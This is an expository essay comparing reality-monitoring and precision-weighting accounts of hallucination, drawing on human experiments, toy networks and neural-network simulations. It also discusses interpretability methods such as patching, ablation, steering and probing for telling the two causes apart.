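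In *Robotically-induced auditory-verbal hallucinations*, Orepic, Bernasconi and colleagues (2023) used a robot to disturb monitoring directly. Healthy people made poking movements while the robot poked them in the back, either in time with their movements or out of step. The mismatch disturbs the brain's ability to recognise its own actions, and can also create a feeling that somebody else is nearby. In two studies of 24 people each, it made people more likely to report hearing a voice when there was none. During the mismatch, these false alarms were more common when people were listening for a stranger's voice than for their own.

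Orepic and colleagues attribute the overall increase to disturbed self-monitoring, and the extra effect for strangers' voices to an expectation of another person. Both mechanisms could plausibly contribute in this way. But a single manipulation produced both the disturbance and the expectation, and the outcome was again a false-alarm rate, so the experiment cannot show how much effect either would have alone.

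Brain imaging has not located the fault either. Kowalski, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia*, reviewed 11 imaging studies of source monitoring in patients and linked it to the medial prefrontal cortex, where a monitor might be, but also to temporal areas that process speech. Sterzer and colleagues describe a study in which the hearing areas of patients with hallucinations responded less than normal when speech was unexpectedly present or absent. They list it as support for weak priors, but one would also expect a smaller response if the brain gave prediction errors too little weight.

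### The search for a reality signal

Experiments on imagination in healthy people test reality monitoring more directly. People who know that real pictures may appear start looking for them, so Dijkstra and Fleming asked each participant for only one reality judgement, about a trial that seemed no different from the earlier ones. Of the 272 people in their first experiment, those who had imagined the pattern that was on the screen and judged it real also rated their *imagery* as more vivid.

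In a second experiment with 339 people, the screen never showed a pattern. Some participants still said that they had seen a real one, and they had rated the vividness of their imagery at 2.8 on average, compared with 2.3 for those who correctly said that they had imagined it. Apparently, even healthy people with normal reality monitoring can mistake vivid imagery for something they see. But the difference in ratings could also arise because people who tend to give high ratings are more inclined to say that a pattern was real. The study also does not show whether patients who hallucinate have stronger imagery or a lower threshold for calling it real.

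Dijkstra and Fleming then reanalysed brain scans of 35 people. Activity in three areas, two of them in the frontal lobes, tracked both how vivid an imagined object was and how visible a real one was. A program trained to tell strong experiences from weak ones of one kind could also do so for the other kind, but with only 52% to 53% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests a weak common code for the strength of an experience, which falls short of a code for whether the experience is real.

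An adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design tests together, is studying whether the brain has such a label, separate from vividness. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues presented its first step, *How does your brain know what's real*, at a vision-science conference in May 2026. Lau's theory predicts a dedicated reality signal. Fleming's higher-order state space model, as the collaborators describe it, uses vividness as the main cue to what is real. On a third view, the higher-order representation also carries the content of the experience.

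Ekhlasi and colleagues took two public sets of brain scans from people who had both seen and imagined objects. They applied a machine-learning method called domain adaptation, which adjusts the activity patterns from one condition until their overall statistics match those from the other. The hope is that, in most regions of interest, this makes it easier to tell which object a person is imagining. The researchers looked for areas where the adjustment brought the two conditions much closer together without helping to identify the object. Such an area would carry information about whether the person is seeing or imagining, but not about which object. They found candidates in the upper middle part of the prefrontal cortex, the upper parietal cortex and the left underside of the occipital lobe.

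These areas are candidates for a reality signal, and the researchers present them as such. Seeing and imagining also differ in effort, attention and vividness, and the people in the scanner presumably knew which they were doing. A stronger test would keep the vividness of imagery equal and compare trials where the person judged its source correctly with trials where they got it wrong. If activity in one of these areas changed with the mistake while the representation of the object stayed the same, that activity would be the separate label the monitoring account requires.

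### What an artificial network allows

Even that test would leave the cause uncertain, because a scan records only the brain activity that accompanies a judgement. A drug such as haloperidol does change brain activity, but it reaches the whole brain. Nobody can return a voice-hearer's prior to normal for a single trial while leaving her reality monitoring unchanged, then count how many false voices remain.

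A researcher can record every internal state of an artificial network, change one, and then undo the change. A network with fixed weights can also start afresh on each trial, whereas a person remembers the previous trial and may have guessed its purpose. If a network made false alarms in the checkerboard task, the researcher could check whether its internal evidence for a tone was too high on all the silent trials or normal on all of them, instead of guessing from the pattern of its answers.

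She would first have to find that evidence. No part of a hidden state is labeled "prior" or "criterion", and a network trained only to give answers may not represent the two separately.

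## Which changes to a network would tell the two causes apart?

The two accounts are easiest to compare in a network that represents its content and its verdict separately, because a researcher can then change one without changing the other.

### What the test network needs

The network needs an input channel, so that the researcher knows what was there to perceive, and a generator that can produce content without input. If every internal state came straight from the input, a reality monitor would have nothing to reject, and the network would have no expectation to overweight.

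Researchers will have the most trouble obtaining a label for "real" that they can read separately from the network's final answer. The discriminator of a generative adversarial network provides one. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on altered states of consciousness, treats the discriminator as a reality monitor with an adjustable threshold, which an experimenter could move without changing the generator. Ordinary language models have no part designed for this, and asking one whether something is real only produces more output.

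Accurate output would not prove that a monitor exists. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably without monitoring the state as such. They therefore ask for experiments in which a first-order process and a second-order one would give different results, and for evidence that the two can be separated inside the model. A theory of hallucination can use a looser definition of a monitor, under which a simple threshold counts if the rest of the network relies on its output.

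### A toy network with two faults

Suppose a network with the healthy weights from the earlier example receives input from the silent room. On the scale where 0 is silence and 1 is a clear voice, its expectation is 0.8 and its input is 0. The input counts four times as much as the expectation, so the network's state is 0.16. Its monitor labels any state above a criterion of 0.5 as "there", so it correctly labels this one "not there".

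Fault A lowers the criterion to 0.1, so the label flips even though the state is still 0.16. Fault B leaves the criterion unchanged but reverses the weights, which raises the state to 0.64, and the intact monitor accepts it. Both networks report a voice in a silent room. Swapping their parts with those of a healthy copy shows which part is responsible.

| Change | State | Criterion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
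| A's state patched into a healthy network | 0.16 | 0.5 | Not there |
| B's state patched into a healthy network | 0.64 | 0.5 | There |
| Healthy state patched into A | 0.16 | 0.1 | There |
| Healthy state patched into B | 0.16 | 0.5 | Not there |
| Healthy monitor transplanted into A | 0.16 | 0.5 | Not there |
| Healthy monitor transplanted into B | 0.64 | 0.5 | There |

Patching B's state into a healthy network makes that network hallucinate, while patching in A's state does not. Replacing the faulty network's monitor with a healthy one stops the hallucination only in A. In the toy model these are the same test, because both combine a faulty network's state with a healthy criterion. Patching a healthy network's state into a faulty one also shows whether a normal state is enough to stop the hallucination.

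Two mild faults can also combine to cause a hallucination. If the criterion falls to 0.3 and the weights become equal, the state is 0.4 and the network reports a voice. Neither change alone would cause this, so correcting either one stops the hallucination. Even if a healthy monitor stops it, then, the weights may have been abnormal. With both faults at full strength, the state of 0.64 far exceeds the criterion of 0.1, and neither repair is enough by itself.

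If the monitor also strengthens what it accepts, as in the earlier example of feedback, A's state rises from 0.16 to 0.56 in five cycles. By then, A's state too would produce the hallucination if copied into a healthy network. The researcher therefore has to copy the state before the first cycle or cut the feedback.

### What each account predicts

The table applies the same reasoning to the main interventions. The first row is about a healthy network, and the other rows are about one that is already hallucinating.

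| Intervention | If the monitor has failed | If precision is misweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate a healthy monitor, holding first-order states fixed | Imagined signals start to pass as real | No hallucination, because the content is unchanged |
| Return the prior's weight to its healthy value | No change | Hallucination stops |
| Return the input's weight to its healthy value | No change | Hallucination stops |
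| Strengthen contrary input step by step | State falls as fast as in a healthy network | State falls slowly |
| Patch the first-order state into a healthy network | No hallucination | Hallucination |
| Transplant a healthy monitor | Hallucination stops | Hallucination continues |
| Switch off generation | Hallucination stops | Hallucination stops |
| Cut feedback from the monitor | State becomes normal, label stays wrong | State and label both stay wrong |

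The first row assumes the ablated monitor lets everything through. If it blocked everything instead, neither kind of hallucination would occur, but the network would also report no voice whenever a real one was present. A strict precision theorist expects no hallucination because a state of 0.16, taken at face value, amounts to perceiving near silence.

The researcher has to return the two weights to their healthy values and go no further, because a larger change can stop the hallucination under either fault. In network A, halving the prior's weight from 1 to 0.5 lowers the state to 0.09, which is too low to meet even the lax criterion. Someone who saw this might conclude that the network's expectations had been too strong, though they were normal. Doubling the input's weight in A has the same effect.

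More evidence can mislead in the same way. Suppose the network receives several separate stretches of silence before it answers, each with the same weight.

| Stretches of silence | State in A (criterion 0.1) | State in B (criterion 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16, there | 0.64, there |
| 2 | 0.09, not there | 0.53, there |
| 3 | 0.06, not there | 0.46, not there |

A and B both yield to evidence, but A yields first. B can be identified by how slowly its state falls. Only a monitor whose label did not depend on the state would keep signaling a voice however long the silence lasted.

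Switching off generation cannot tell the two accounts apart, since both require the network to generate something. Without the expectation, the state is 0 in both A and B, and both monitors reject it. The test is still worth running because a hallucination that persisted would need another cause, such as noise in the input channel or a monitor that accepts everything.

Disconnecting the input is different from supplying silence. With no input to weigh, even the healthy network's state rises to 0.8 and passes its criterion, so a researcher looking for a fault should leave the input connected.

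### Measuring the two functions separately

In neuropsychology, the best evidence that two functions depend on separate mechanisms is a double dissociation. The two functions here are turning input into content and turning content into a label. A researcher can measure the first by varying the input and reading the network's internal state, and the second by patching in a fixed set of states and reading the label.

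| Network | State for silence | State for a voice | Label for a patched 0.16 | Label for a patched 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.16 | 0.96 | Not there | There |
| Fault A | 0.16 | 0.96 | There | There |
| Fault B | 0.64 | 0.84 | Not there | There |

Fault A changes only the labels, and fault B changes only the states. Every network receives the same patched states, so B's monitor is not judged on the bad material it normally receives. Finding both patterns in one architecture would be good evidence that the two accounts describe different causes in it. There would be no such evidence if every attempt to damage the labels also damaged the content.

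That failure might only mean that she ablated the wrong thing. Suppose two neurons both carry the content $s$ and the label $l$, one as $s + l$ and the other as $s - l$. Silencing either neuron harms both functions. But half the difference between the neurons' activations is $l$, so a researcher could remove the label and leave the content intact.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this idea into a general method. They look for a matrix $Q$ that re-expresses a hidden state $h$ in new coordinates, with one block for each function and a third for everything else. Then they set one block to zero and convert back:

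$$h' = Q^{-1} M Q\, h$$

where $M$ is a matrix that erases the chosen block and keeps the rest.

One experiment used recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward as they process a sequence, trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with tanh units, a common type, ablating individual neurons gave no double dissociation between the tasks, with an index of 0.00. The index rose to 0.37 when the ablated blocks were found by rotating the coordinates, and to 0.47 with a more flexible transformation. Ablating neurons one at a time could likewise miss a reality monitor whose neurons also represent the content it checks.

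### An experiment close to this design

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed a vision-language model either a picture or a blank grey image. On some trials, they also steered the model by adding the direction for a concept, such as "dog", to its internal activity. They then asked the model to name what it saw, say whether they had injected a thought, and name the thought.

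Of the six models tested, only Gemma-3-27B named the injected concepts more often than steering alone would explain. In 34.7% of trials with a grey image, it reported an injection and named the right concept without claiming to see it. It reported an injection in only three of the 972 trials that had none, and never when the researchers injected a random direction of the same relative strength.

Two further interventions resemble rows of the table. When the question about the injection came before the question about what was in the picture, correct reports vanished. The researchers then added a direction that separated states leading to "yes" from states leading to "no", and correct reports returned in 38.7% of trials, so the concept had been available and only the report was missing. With a differently worded introduction, adding the same direction made the model say "yes" more often, but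 correct reports stayed at 2.7%, and in 49% of trials the model still included the concept among the things it said it saw. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues call the first pattern a closed report gate and the second source misattribution, but they caution that the intervention does not isolate two separate circuits.

Under the standard prompt, the same direction acted much like a lowered criterion. It raised the false alarm rate on trials without an injection to 83%, and the model made up thoughts such as "apple". Strengthening the injection instead raised the share of trials in which the model claimed to *see* the concept, from 0% at the weakest setting to 51% at a setting four times as strong. An intact monitor could produce that result, just as it would accept unusually vivid imagery.

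The experiment shows that researchers can control content and source independently in a large model, but it does not decide between the two accounts. Its labels are words in the model's answer, and those words depend heavily on the prompt. Also, nobody changed how the model weights expectation against the image.

### Damaging the monitor before training

So far the network's weights have been fixed. If the network keeps learning, Gershman predicts that a damaged discriminator will distort that learning and the generator will start producing unrealistic samples. He suggests looking for this in people with schizophrenia or prefrontal damage, but one could test it more directly by damaging a network's discriminator and continuing to train the network.

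Suppose a network is trained on 100 clips, 20 of them containing a voice, and internally generates a voice during 40 of the silent ones. A healthy monitor rejects all 40, and the network learns a prior of 20% for voices. A monitor that accepts half of them adds 20 false examples, which raises the learned prior to 40%. The original fault was in the monitor, but anyone who examined the network only after training would find that the prior was wrong too.

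Misweighted precision could also corrupt learning if the network trains on its own distorted percepts. To separate the two causes, the researcher could label every training example with its correct source. This would protect a network with failed reality monitoring, because it would discard everything it had imagined. In a network with misweighted precision, a silent clip would still enter the training data as 0.64, correctly labeled as external.

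Learning from imperfectly checked data is not always harmful. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses models that retrain on their own output after a flawed verifier has filtered it. In the simple linear case, retraining can improve the model in the short term, depending on how much data it generates and how biased and selective the verifier is. The parallel with Gershman's discriminator is loose, because the verifier assesses quality rather than source. Even so, a network that kept learning well after mild damage to its discriminator would not refute his account.

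His prediction also assumes that a discriminator drives learning. *A role for cortical interneurons as adversarial discriminators* proposes testing this in animals by altering the activity of some neurons during sleep. If the brain learns by making its waking and sleeping activity match, the neurons' responses to real stimuli should drift towards the altered pattern over several nights. *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* predicts that poor sleepers are more likely to mistake their hallucinations for reality, because in its model, losing REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, impairs the discriminator.

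### Ablations are not clean removals

Setting a monitor's activity to zero sounds like removing it, but zero may be an extreme value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every such intervention on one scale. If a neuron's activity is $a$ on one input and $a'$ on a contrasting input, then setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

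A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the contrast, and −1 swaps in the opposite value.

Suppose a monitor neuron has an activity of 6 for real signals and 4 for imagined ones. Setting it to 5, the midpoint, during a real signal removes the information that the signal is real. Setting it to zero moves it five units below the midpoint, five times as far as an imagined signal normally does. This gives the rest of the network a strong indication that the signal is imagined, instead of removing the monitor's influence. If the network then rejects real input, the ablation has caused a new fault.

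The rest of the network can also hide what an ablation removed. Researchers call this self-repair because other parts seem to compensate for the missing one. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of these parts are counterweights that already opposed the ablated part before it was removed. If a monitor contributes 10 points to a verdict, and a counterweight contributes −2 while the monitor is active and +1 when its signal is gone, ablating the monitor lowers the total from 8 to 1. The monitor then appears to contribute 7 points instead of 10. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 downstream neurons and directions changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those 68 acted as counterweights.

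*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes backups that are harder to spot because, in the intact network, a dormant backup examined on its own may be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part. Its method removes the main part first, then looks for parts whose own ablation has become more damaging. The two papers differ on how much of this compensation is already happening before the ablation. On either view, a weak effect from ablating one suspected monitor is poor evidence that the network has none. Graded doses followed by joint ablations would be a better test.

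Two networks rarely encode things in the same way, so a researcher who transplants a monitor from one to another usually has to train a translator for the states it receives. If she trains the translator until the answers come out right, the translator rather than the monitor may have repaired the fault. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) warns that a successful translation does not necessarily mean that two networks do a task in the same way, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes successful joins between networks that had learned to use different visual cues. A monitor saved from the same network before the damage needs no translator, as long as the rest of the network has not changed since.

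### Right answers from unnatural states

Steering and patching can put a network into states it would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometrical example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all of a network's normal states for one category lie inside a circle. Combining the horizontal position of a state at the far right edge with the vertical position of one at the very top gives a point outside the circle, about 1.4 radii from its centre, even though both coordinates come from normal states.

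This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It can also activate pathways that the network never normally uses, so that the experiment produces the expected result for the wrong reason. If a researcher steered a healthy network hard enough to make it report a voice, she would have found one way to cause the report, but it might be unrelated to how the network hallucinates without steering.

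Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so ordinary behaviour did not change, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far an altered state lies from normal ones did worse than guessing at detecting these interventions, because they tended to produce states closer to normal than other interventions did.

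Liu and Chen use a better test, which restricts each later neuron to the range it covers on normal runs with the same answer and then checks whether the intervention still works. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Methods that search for an effective direction are especially risky. On the pronoun task, when a pathway that pushed individual neurons out of range was present during the search, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through it. The same caution applies to searching for a "monitor direction" until one changes the label.

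The planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't show how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no successful interventions that relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task relied on them when the search could not use the direction that carried the genuine signal.

It helps to keep pushes small, because size alone can change behaviour. Kazei measured each push as a fraction of the state's own size and compared it with random pushes of equal size. In Qwen3-1.7B, random pushes smaller than the state had little effect, but one of the larger ones also disrupted the model's refusals. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a general model of this, in which abilities degrade as steering moves activity away from its usual region. The path also matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry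 of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering along the curve on which normal states lie gives more natural output than steering in a straight line.

### Probes that read the question

To find a label inside a network, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. A probe can succeed without detecting any information the network has about itself. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which language models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states, which looked like a form of introspection. Simple classifiers given only the representations of the words before any layer had processed them predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better.

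Kazei found that a probe of Qwen3-1.7B could identify with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. But classifiers given only the question's text reached about 94% to 95%, because nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year. A fair test of a probe therefore measures how far it outperforms the best classifier given only the prompt.

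If one set of prompts includes a picture and the other asks the network to imagine it, a probe for "seen" and "imagined" could easily detect the instruction instead of the network's own label. It would be more informative to keep the prompt the same and look at trials on which the network gets the source wrong. On those trials, a probe that has found the network's label should agree with the network's mistake, while one that reads the input should still give the true source.

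Even a probe that passes may have found a trace that the network does not use. In one of Kazei's tests, two directions separated refusals from wrong answers equally well, but steering with one had only half the effect of steering with the other. The researcher therefore has to change the supposed label and see what happens.

The label may also mean something other than "real". Singh and colleagues tested four models with prompts that pushed them towards a concept, without tampering with their internals. The models often reported tampering anyway, apparently because they detected something unusual rather than an intervention. A supposed reality monitor could likewise confuse "imagined" with "odd", so the test set needs ordinary imagined signals as well as strange real ones.

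### Networks with no separate monitor

Even in a network with no monitor, a researcher could find a direction that makes it answer "yes" more often, and the effect would look just like fault A. A direction that affects only yes-or-no answers is a response bias. For a direction to count as a monitor's verdict, flipping it should also change whether the network mentions the voice in a description, acts on the voice, and learns from the clip, all without altering the content.

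An injection can change a model's captions much more than its answers to direct questions. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected the visual direction for an absent object into Gemma-3-27B, 87% of its captions for real photographs mentioned the object. When asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, the model answered "yes" only 12% to 19% of the time, compared with 7% without an injection. Injecting an unrelated concept or a random direction had a similar effect on these answers. If the researchers had asked only the direct question, they would have missed nearly all of the hallucinations.

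## What happened when researchers built networks that hallucinate?

Most networks researchers have built to model human hallucination have no monitor, so a failed monitor cannot explain why those networks hallucinate. Each simulation shows that some other fault is enough to produce something like a hallucination, but not that the same fault causes hallucinations in people. Supporters of the rival account can sometimes describe the same result in their own terms.

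### Networks that lost their sight

*Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013) modelled the visions that some people have after losing their sight. The researchers used a deep Boltzmann machine, a generative network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the units connected to them. An input layer held the image, and three hidden layers above it learned to represent its contents. They trained one network on 60,000 pictures of simple shapes and another on 60,000 handwritten digits.

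Unit $i$ switches on with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_i + u_i)}}$$

where $u_i$ is the total signal from connected units and $b_i$ is the unit's bias, which sets how readily it switches on without any signal. After training, the researchers recorded each unit's normal average activity. They then made every image blank and let each unit adjust its bias in small steps to restore that average:

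$$\Delta b_i = \eta\,(\text{normal activity} - \text{current activity})$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Real neurons regulate their own excitability in a similar way over hours or days.

Suppose a unit has a bias of −3 and receives a signal of 3 when its preferred shape is present and 0 otherwise. It is on 50% of the time with the shape and 5% without it, or 27% on average if the shape appears in half the pictures. When the input goes blank, its activity falls to 5%. The bias then rises to about −1, which brings the average back to 27%, so the unit is on more than five times as often as it was when the input first went blank, even though there is still no shape.

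At first the network's internal states matched the blank input, but after a delay, shapes or digits abruptly appeared in them. People who suddenly go blind can also have a delay, of hours or days, before their visions begin. Although each unit in the network was correcting only its own activity, the result was images rather than noise because the connections between units had not changed, and they made the units switch on in learned combinations. When Reichert and colleagues blanked only the top half of the input, the hallucinations stayed in that half, and most were of small shapes that could fit there.

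The same adjustment helps when the damage is milder. Recognition collapsed at first when 65% of the pixels in each picture were blacked out, but it recovered almost to its normal level as the units adapted.

This network had no monitor. The researchers used a second copy of it to turn hidden states back into pictures, and a classifier to judge how much the pictures looked like digits, but neither affected the network under study. The researchers suggest that patients know their visions are unreal because the brain areas used for reasoning are unharmed. That is plausible, but the model has no such areas.

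Raising a unit's bias from −3 to −1 has the same effect on that unit as adding 2 to its log prior odds or lowering its criterion by 2. The unit's activity is part of the picture, so the fault changes the content and is not a failure of monitoring. A supporter of the monitoring account could still accept that the simulation explains why the imagery becomes too strong, and add that a monitor must then judge it.

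Reichert and colleagues say that the hallucinations could be described, at a high level, as priors that are too strong. *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, a 2026 review of Charles Bonnet syndrome, similarly treats lost vision as a fall in sensory precision, to which the brain adapts by becoming more excitable. In the simulation, however, the input kept its normal weight. In one of its experiments, the researchers showed the network a single unchanging picture. The network represented it correctly at first, but as its units adapted, it began to represent other objects. When the researchers modestly increased the influence of signals travelling up from the input, the network represented the real picture again. The fault was in the units' biases, but someone who saw only this repair might conclude that the input had been underweighted.

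The effect of a lesion in this model also depended on its timing. Silencing the first hidden layer of a network that was already hallucinating stopped the hallucinations, but when the researchers silenced that layer before the network adapted, hallucinations still developed in the layers above. So an ablation that stops a hallucination shows that the hallucination currently depends on that part, but not that the part is needed to produce one.

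### Turning down precision

Adams and colleagues simulated a listener with a model of a birdsong's structure. In the model, a slow process at the second level shaped a faster one at the first level, which set the pitch and loudness of each chirp. They played the song without its last three chirps and varied the precisions, which they give as logarithms.

| Condition | Sensory log precision | Second-level log precision | Result |
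|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2 | 16 | A brief false chirp where the first missing one was due |
| Weak high-level prior | 2 | 2 | A real chirp missed, and a weaker reaction to the silence |
| Weak prior and weak senses | −2 | 2 | False percepts during the song and after it ended |

The healthy precisions matched the actual noise in the song, so in the last row the sensory input was as reliable as before, but the model gave it too little weight.

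It is less clear which expectation was too strong. Lowering a log precision by 4 divides the precision by about 55, while lowering it by 14 divides it by more than a million. The hallucinating model therefore gave its second-level expectations much less weight relative to the senses than the healthy model did. If the first-level log precision stayed at its stated value of 8, the expectations that gained weight were those about how the sound changes from moment to moment. That may be why the false song kept roughly the right tempo but lost its pitch and larger structure. Describing this simulation as a case of "strong priors" is misleading without saying which level they were on.

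The model had no separate monitor. Adams and colleagues still call the underlying fault a failure of metacognition, because precision is a belief about how reliable another belief is. *Sharing the World* similarly describes the label in Lau's theory as an estimate of how accurate and precise the brain's representation is. Although these descriptions make the two accounts seem almost the same, changing the precisions in the simulation changed the sound that the model inferred, and the model had no label that could be wrong while the inferred sound was right.

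A precision fault can also cause mistakes about the source of a sensation. *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Lanillos, Oliva and colleagues, 2019) describes another simulation by Adams's group, this one of touch. The model failed to lower the precision of sensations it had caused, and when the researchers raised the precision of its prior beliefs to compensate, it had difficulty distinguishing its own touch from someone else's. Patients' mistakes about the source of a sensation therefore do not by themselves show that they have a separate, broken monitor.

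In the conversation model by Benrimoh and colleagues, hallucination depended on what the simulated person expected as well as on sensory precision. She had six possible plans, each a different sequence of speaking and listening, and had to infer which one she was following and whether a voice was present. With all six plans available, she heard no false voices even at the lowest precision, though at that setting she once failed to hear her own voice. The researchers then deleted the plan she had settled on. She still did not hallucinate at high precision, but she became unsure at medium precision and heard a voice in silence at the lowest.

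The simulated agent heard the false voice at the third step. Its bodily feedback indicated that it had spoken at the second step and then stopped, and both plans that still fit this feedback had it listening to a voice next. Its hearing was too imprecise to correct that expectation. Raising the agent's confidence in its plans could also produce a false voice, but only with some sets of plans and only when sensory precision was already low.

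This model had no monitor either, and its result is easier to redescribe than the birdsong result. The listener's hearing had only two states, "listening to a voice" and "not listening to a voice". The model did not represent what the voice said or sounded like, so the content of the listener's perception was simply the judgment that a voice was present. In such a model, a stronger expectation of a voice has the same effect as a lower criterion for detecting one. Benrimoh and colleagues present their model as showing only one way to generate a hallucination. *Computational Mechanism for the Effect of Psychosis Community Treatment* adds that changes in the model's settings did not carry over from one trial to the next, so the model cannot show how an illness begins or becomes chronic.

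### Counting the same signal twice

In 2013 Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed a fault called circular inference, which does not fit neatly into either account. In their model, higher and lower levels exchange messages until their beliefs settle. Each level should subtract from its message what it has just received from the other level, since otherwise a signal can return to its source and be counted as new evidence. Circular inference occurs when this subtraction fails, which they suggested happens when the brain has too little inhibition to balance its excitation.

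A version with only two levels, adapted from the equations that Lanillos and colleagues give, is enough to show the effect. Let $b$ be a level's belief that a voice is present, in log odds, and $m$ a message:

$$m_{\text{up}} = w\,(b_{\text{low}} - \alpha_{\text{up}}\, m_{\text{down}}), \qquad m_{\text{down}} = w\,(b_{\text{high}} - \alpha_{\text{down}}\, m_{\text{up}})$$

The lower belief is the sensory evidence plus $m_{\text{down}}$, and the higher belief is the prior plus $m_{\text{up}}$. Each $\alpha$ is 1 if the subtraction works and 0 if it fails. Suppose the connection strength $w$ is 0.8 and the hiss of the room happens to favour a voice by 1. The prior is −1.5 because the woman expects to be alone.

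| Condition | Probability of a voice, lower level | Probability of a voice, higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Both subtractions work | 45% | 33% |
| Sensory evidence returns ($\alpha_{\text{down}} = 0$) | 61% | 33% |
| Prior returns ($\alpha_{\text{up}} = 0$) | 45% | 16% |
| Both return | 36% | 13% |

In the second row, the evidence travels up, comes back down as if it were an expectation, and counts 1.64 times instead of once, which is enough for the network to classify a hiss as a probable voice. With both subtractions broken, the network reaches the same conclusion as the healthy one, but with more confidence. Lanillos and colleagues report the same pattern for the original model, which still reached a proper conclusion when both loops were equally impaired but overestimated the sensory evidence when only the ascending loop was impaired.

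Counting the evidence 1.64 times has the same effect on the lower belief as giving it 64% more weight, so a supporter of the precision account could call this misweighted precision, although the overweighted signal would be the input rather than the expectation. A supporter of the monitoring account could point out that the subtraction keeps track of where a signal came from, and that without it the network treats its own returning signal as new input from outside. This is reality monitoring only in a loose sense, because the tracking is spread over every connection and its failure changes the content itself.

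*Hallucinations Under Psychedelics and in the Schizophrenia Spectrum* notes that the loops in circular inference make upward and downward messages abnormally correlated. In the healthy example, the downward message depends only on the prior. When sensory evidence loops back down, the downward message also rises and falls with the hiss. Multiplying the weight of the evidence would not cause this, so a researcher with access to both messages could tell the two faults apart even if they produced identical answers.

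In people, researchers have had to rely on participants' answers. Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, gave patients and healthy volunteers a fishing task. Participants saw how likely a fish was to come from each of two lakes, then the proportion of red fish in each lake, and judged which lake a red fish had come from. Simple Bayesian inference could not explain either group's answers, and a model with loops fitted better. The loops that overcount evidence were stronger in patients and were associated with more severe positive symptoms, which include hallucinations and delusions. The loops that overcount priors were associated with negative symptoms, such as loss of emotional expression.

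This counts against the idea that overweighted expectations explain the positive symptoms of schizophrenia in general. It is weaker evidence about hallucinations, because the measure combined them with delusions and because reasoning about fish is very different from hearing a voice.

### A waking network pushed towards dreaming

Bredenberg, Normandin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics*, tested the idea that drugs such as LSD and psilocybin put the waking brain into a partly dreaming state. They trained networks on images with an established method called Wake-Sleep. In the wake phase, signals from the image drive the network, and its top-down connections learn to reproduce the resulting activity. In the sleep phase, the top-down connections drive the network, and the bottom-up ones learn. A number, $\alpha$, sets the balance between the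 two states, from 0 for fully awake to 1 for fully asleep. The researchers simulated a drug by raising $\alpha$ while the network was processing an image.

As $\alpha$ rose, a network trained on digits began to add strokes that were not in the picture. At the highest values, the output had nothing to do with the input but still had the smooth strokes and rough form of a digit. Digit-like patterns also appeared when the input was all black. The researchers compare these patterns to the visions that drug users have with their eyes closed. Networks trained on photographs produced ripples because they had not learned to generate realistic scenes.

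The researchers also ran two controls. An untrained network, and a trained one in which they merely made the units noisier, both produced something like white noise. The structure in the hallucinations therefore depended on learned top-down connections. (The drugs also make the connections between real neurons change more easily. The model reproduced this too, but so did the control with noisier units, so it is not evidence for the dreaming hypothesis in particular.)

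Raising $\alpha$ closely resembles giving too much weight to expectation, and it changes the content directly. One possible source of support for the monitoring account is Wake-Sleep learning, where $\alpha$ can also control which connections learn and so works as a record of whether activity came from outside or from within. But this record governs learning, not whether the network accepts an image as real.

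### Many faults are enough

Lanillos and colleagues describe older simulations in which other faults caused hallucinations. In 1997 Ralph Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan built a network that turned speech sounds into words, then removed its weakest connections. Removing about 30% improved its recognition of words, but removing many more made it miss real words and output words during silence. In 1995 David Horn and Eytan Ruppin weakened the input to a memory network and strengthened its internal connections and background noise. When they also changed how it learned, the network kept recalling stored memories without a prompt, although it could still retrieve memories normally.

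Lanillos and colleagues write that the speech network supported the theory that people who hear voices mistake their own inner speech for someone else's. It is hard to see how, because the network as they describe it has no inner speech and nothing that represents who is speaking. One could just as easily say that the pruned network relied too much on its expectations, though it had no precision setting and its builders had changed only the number of connections.

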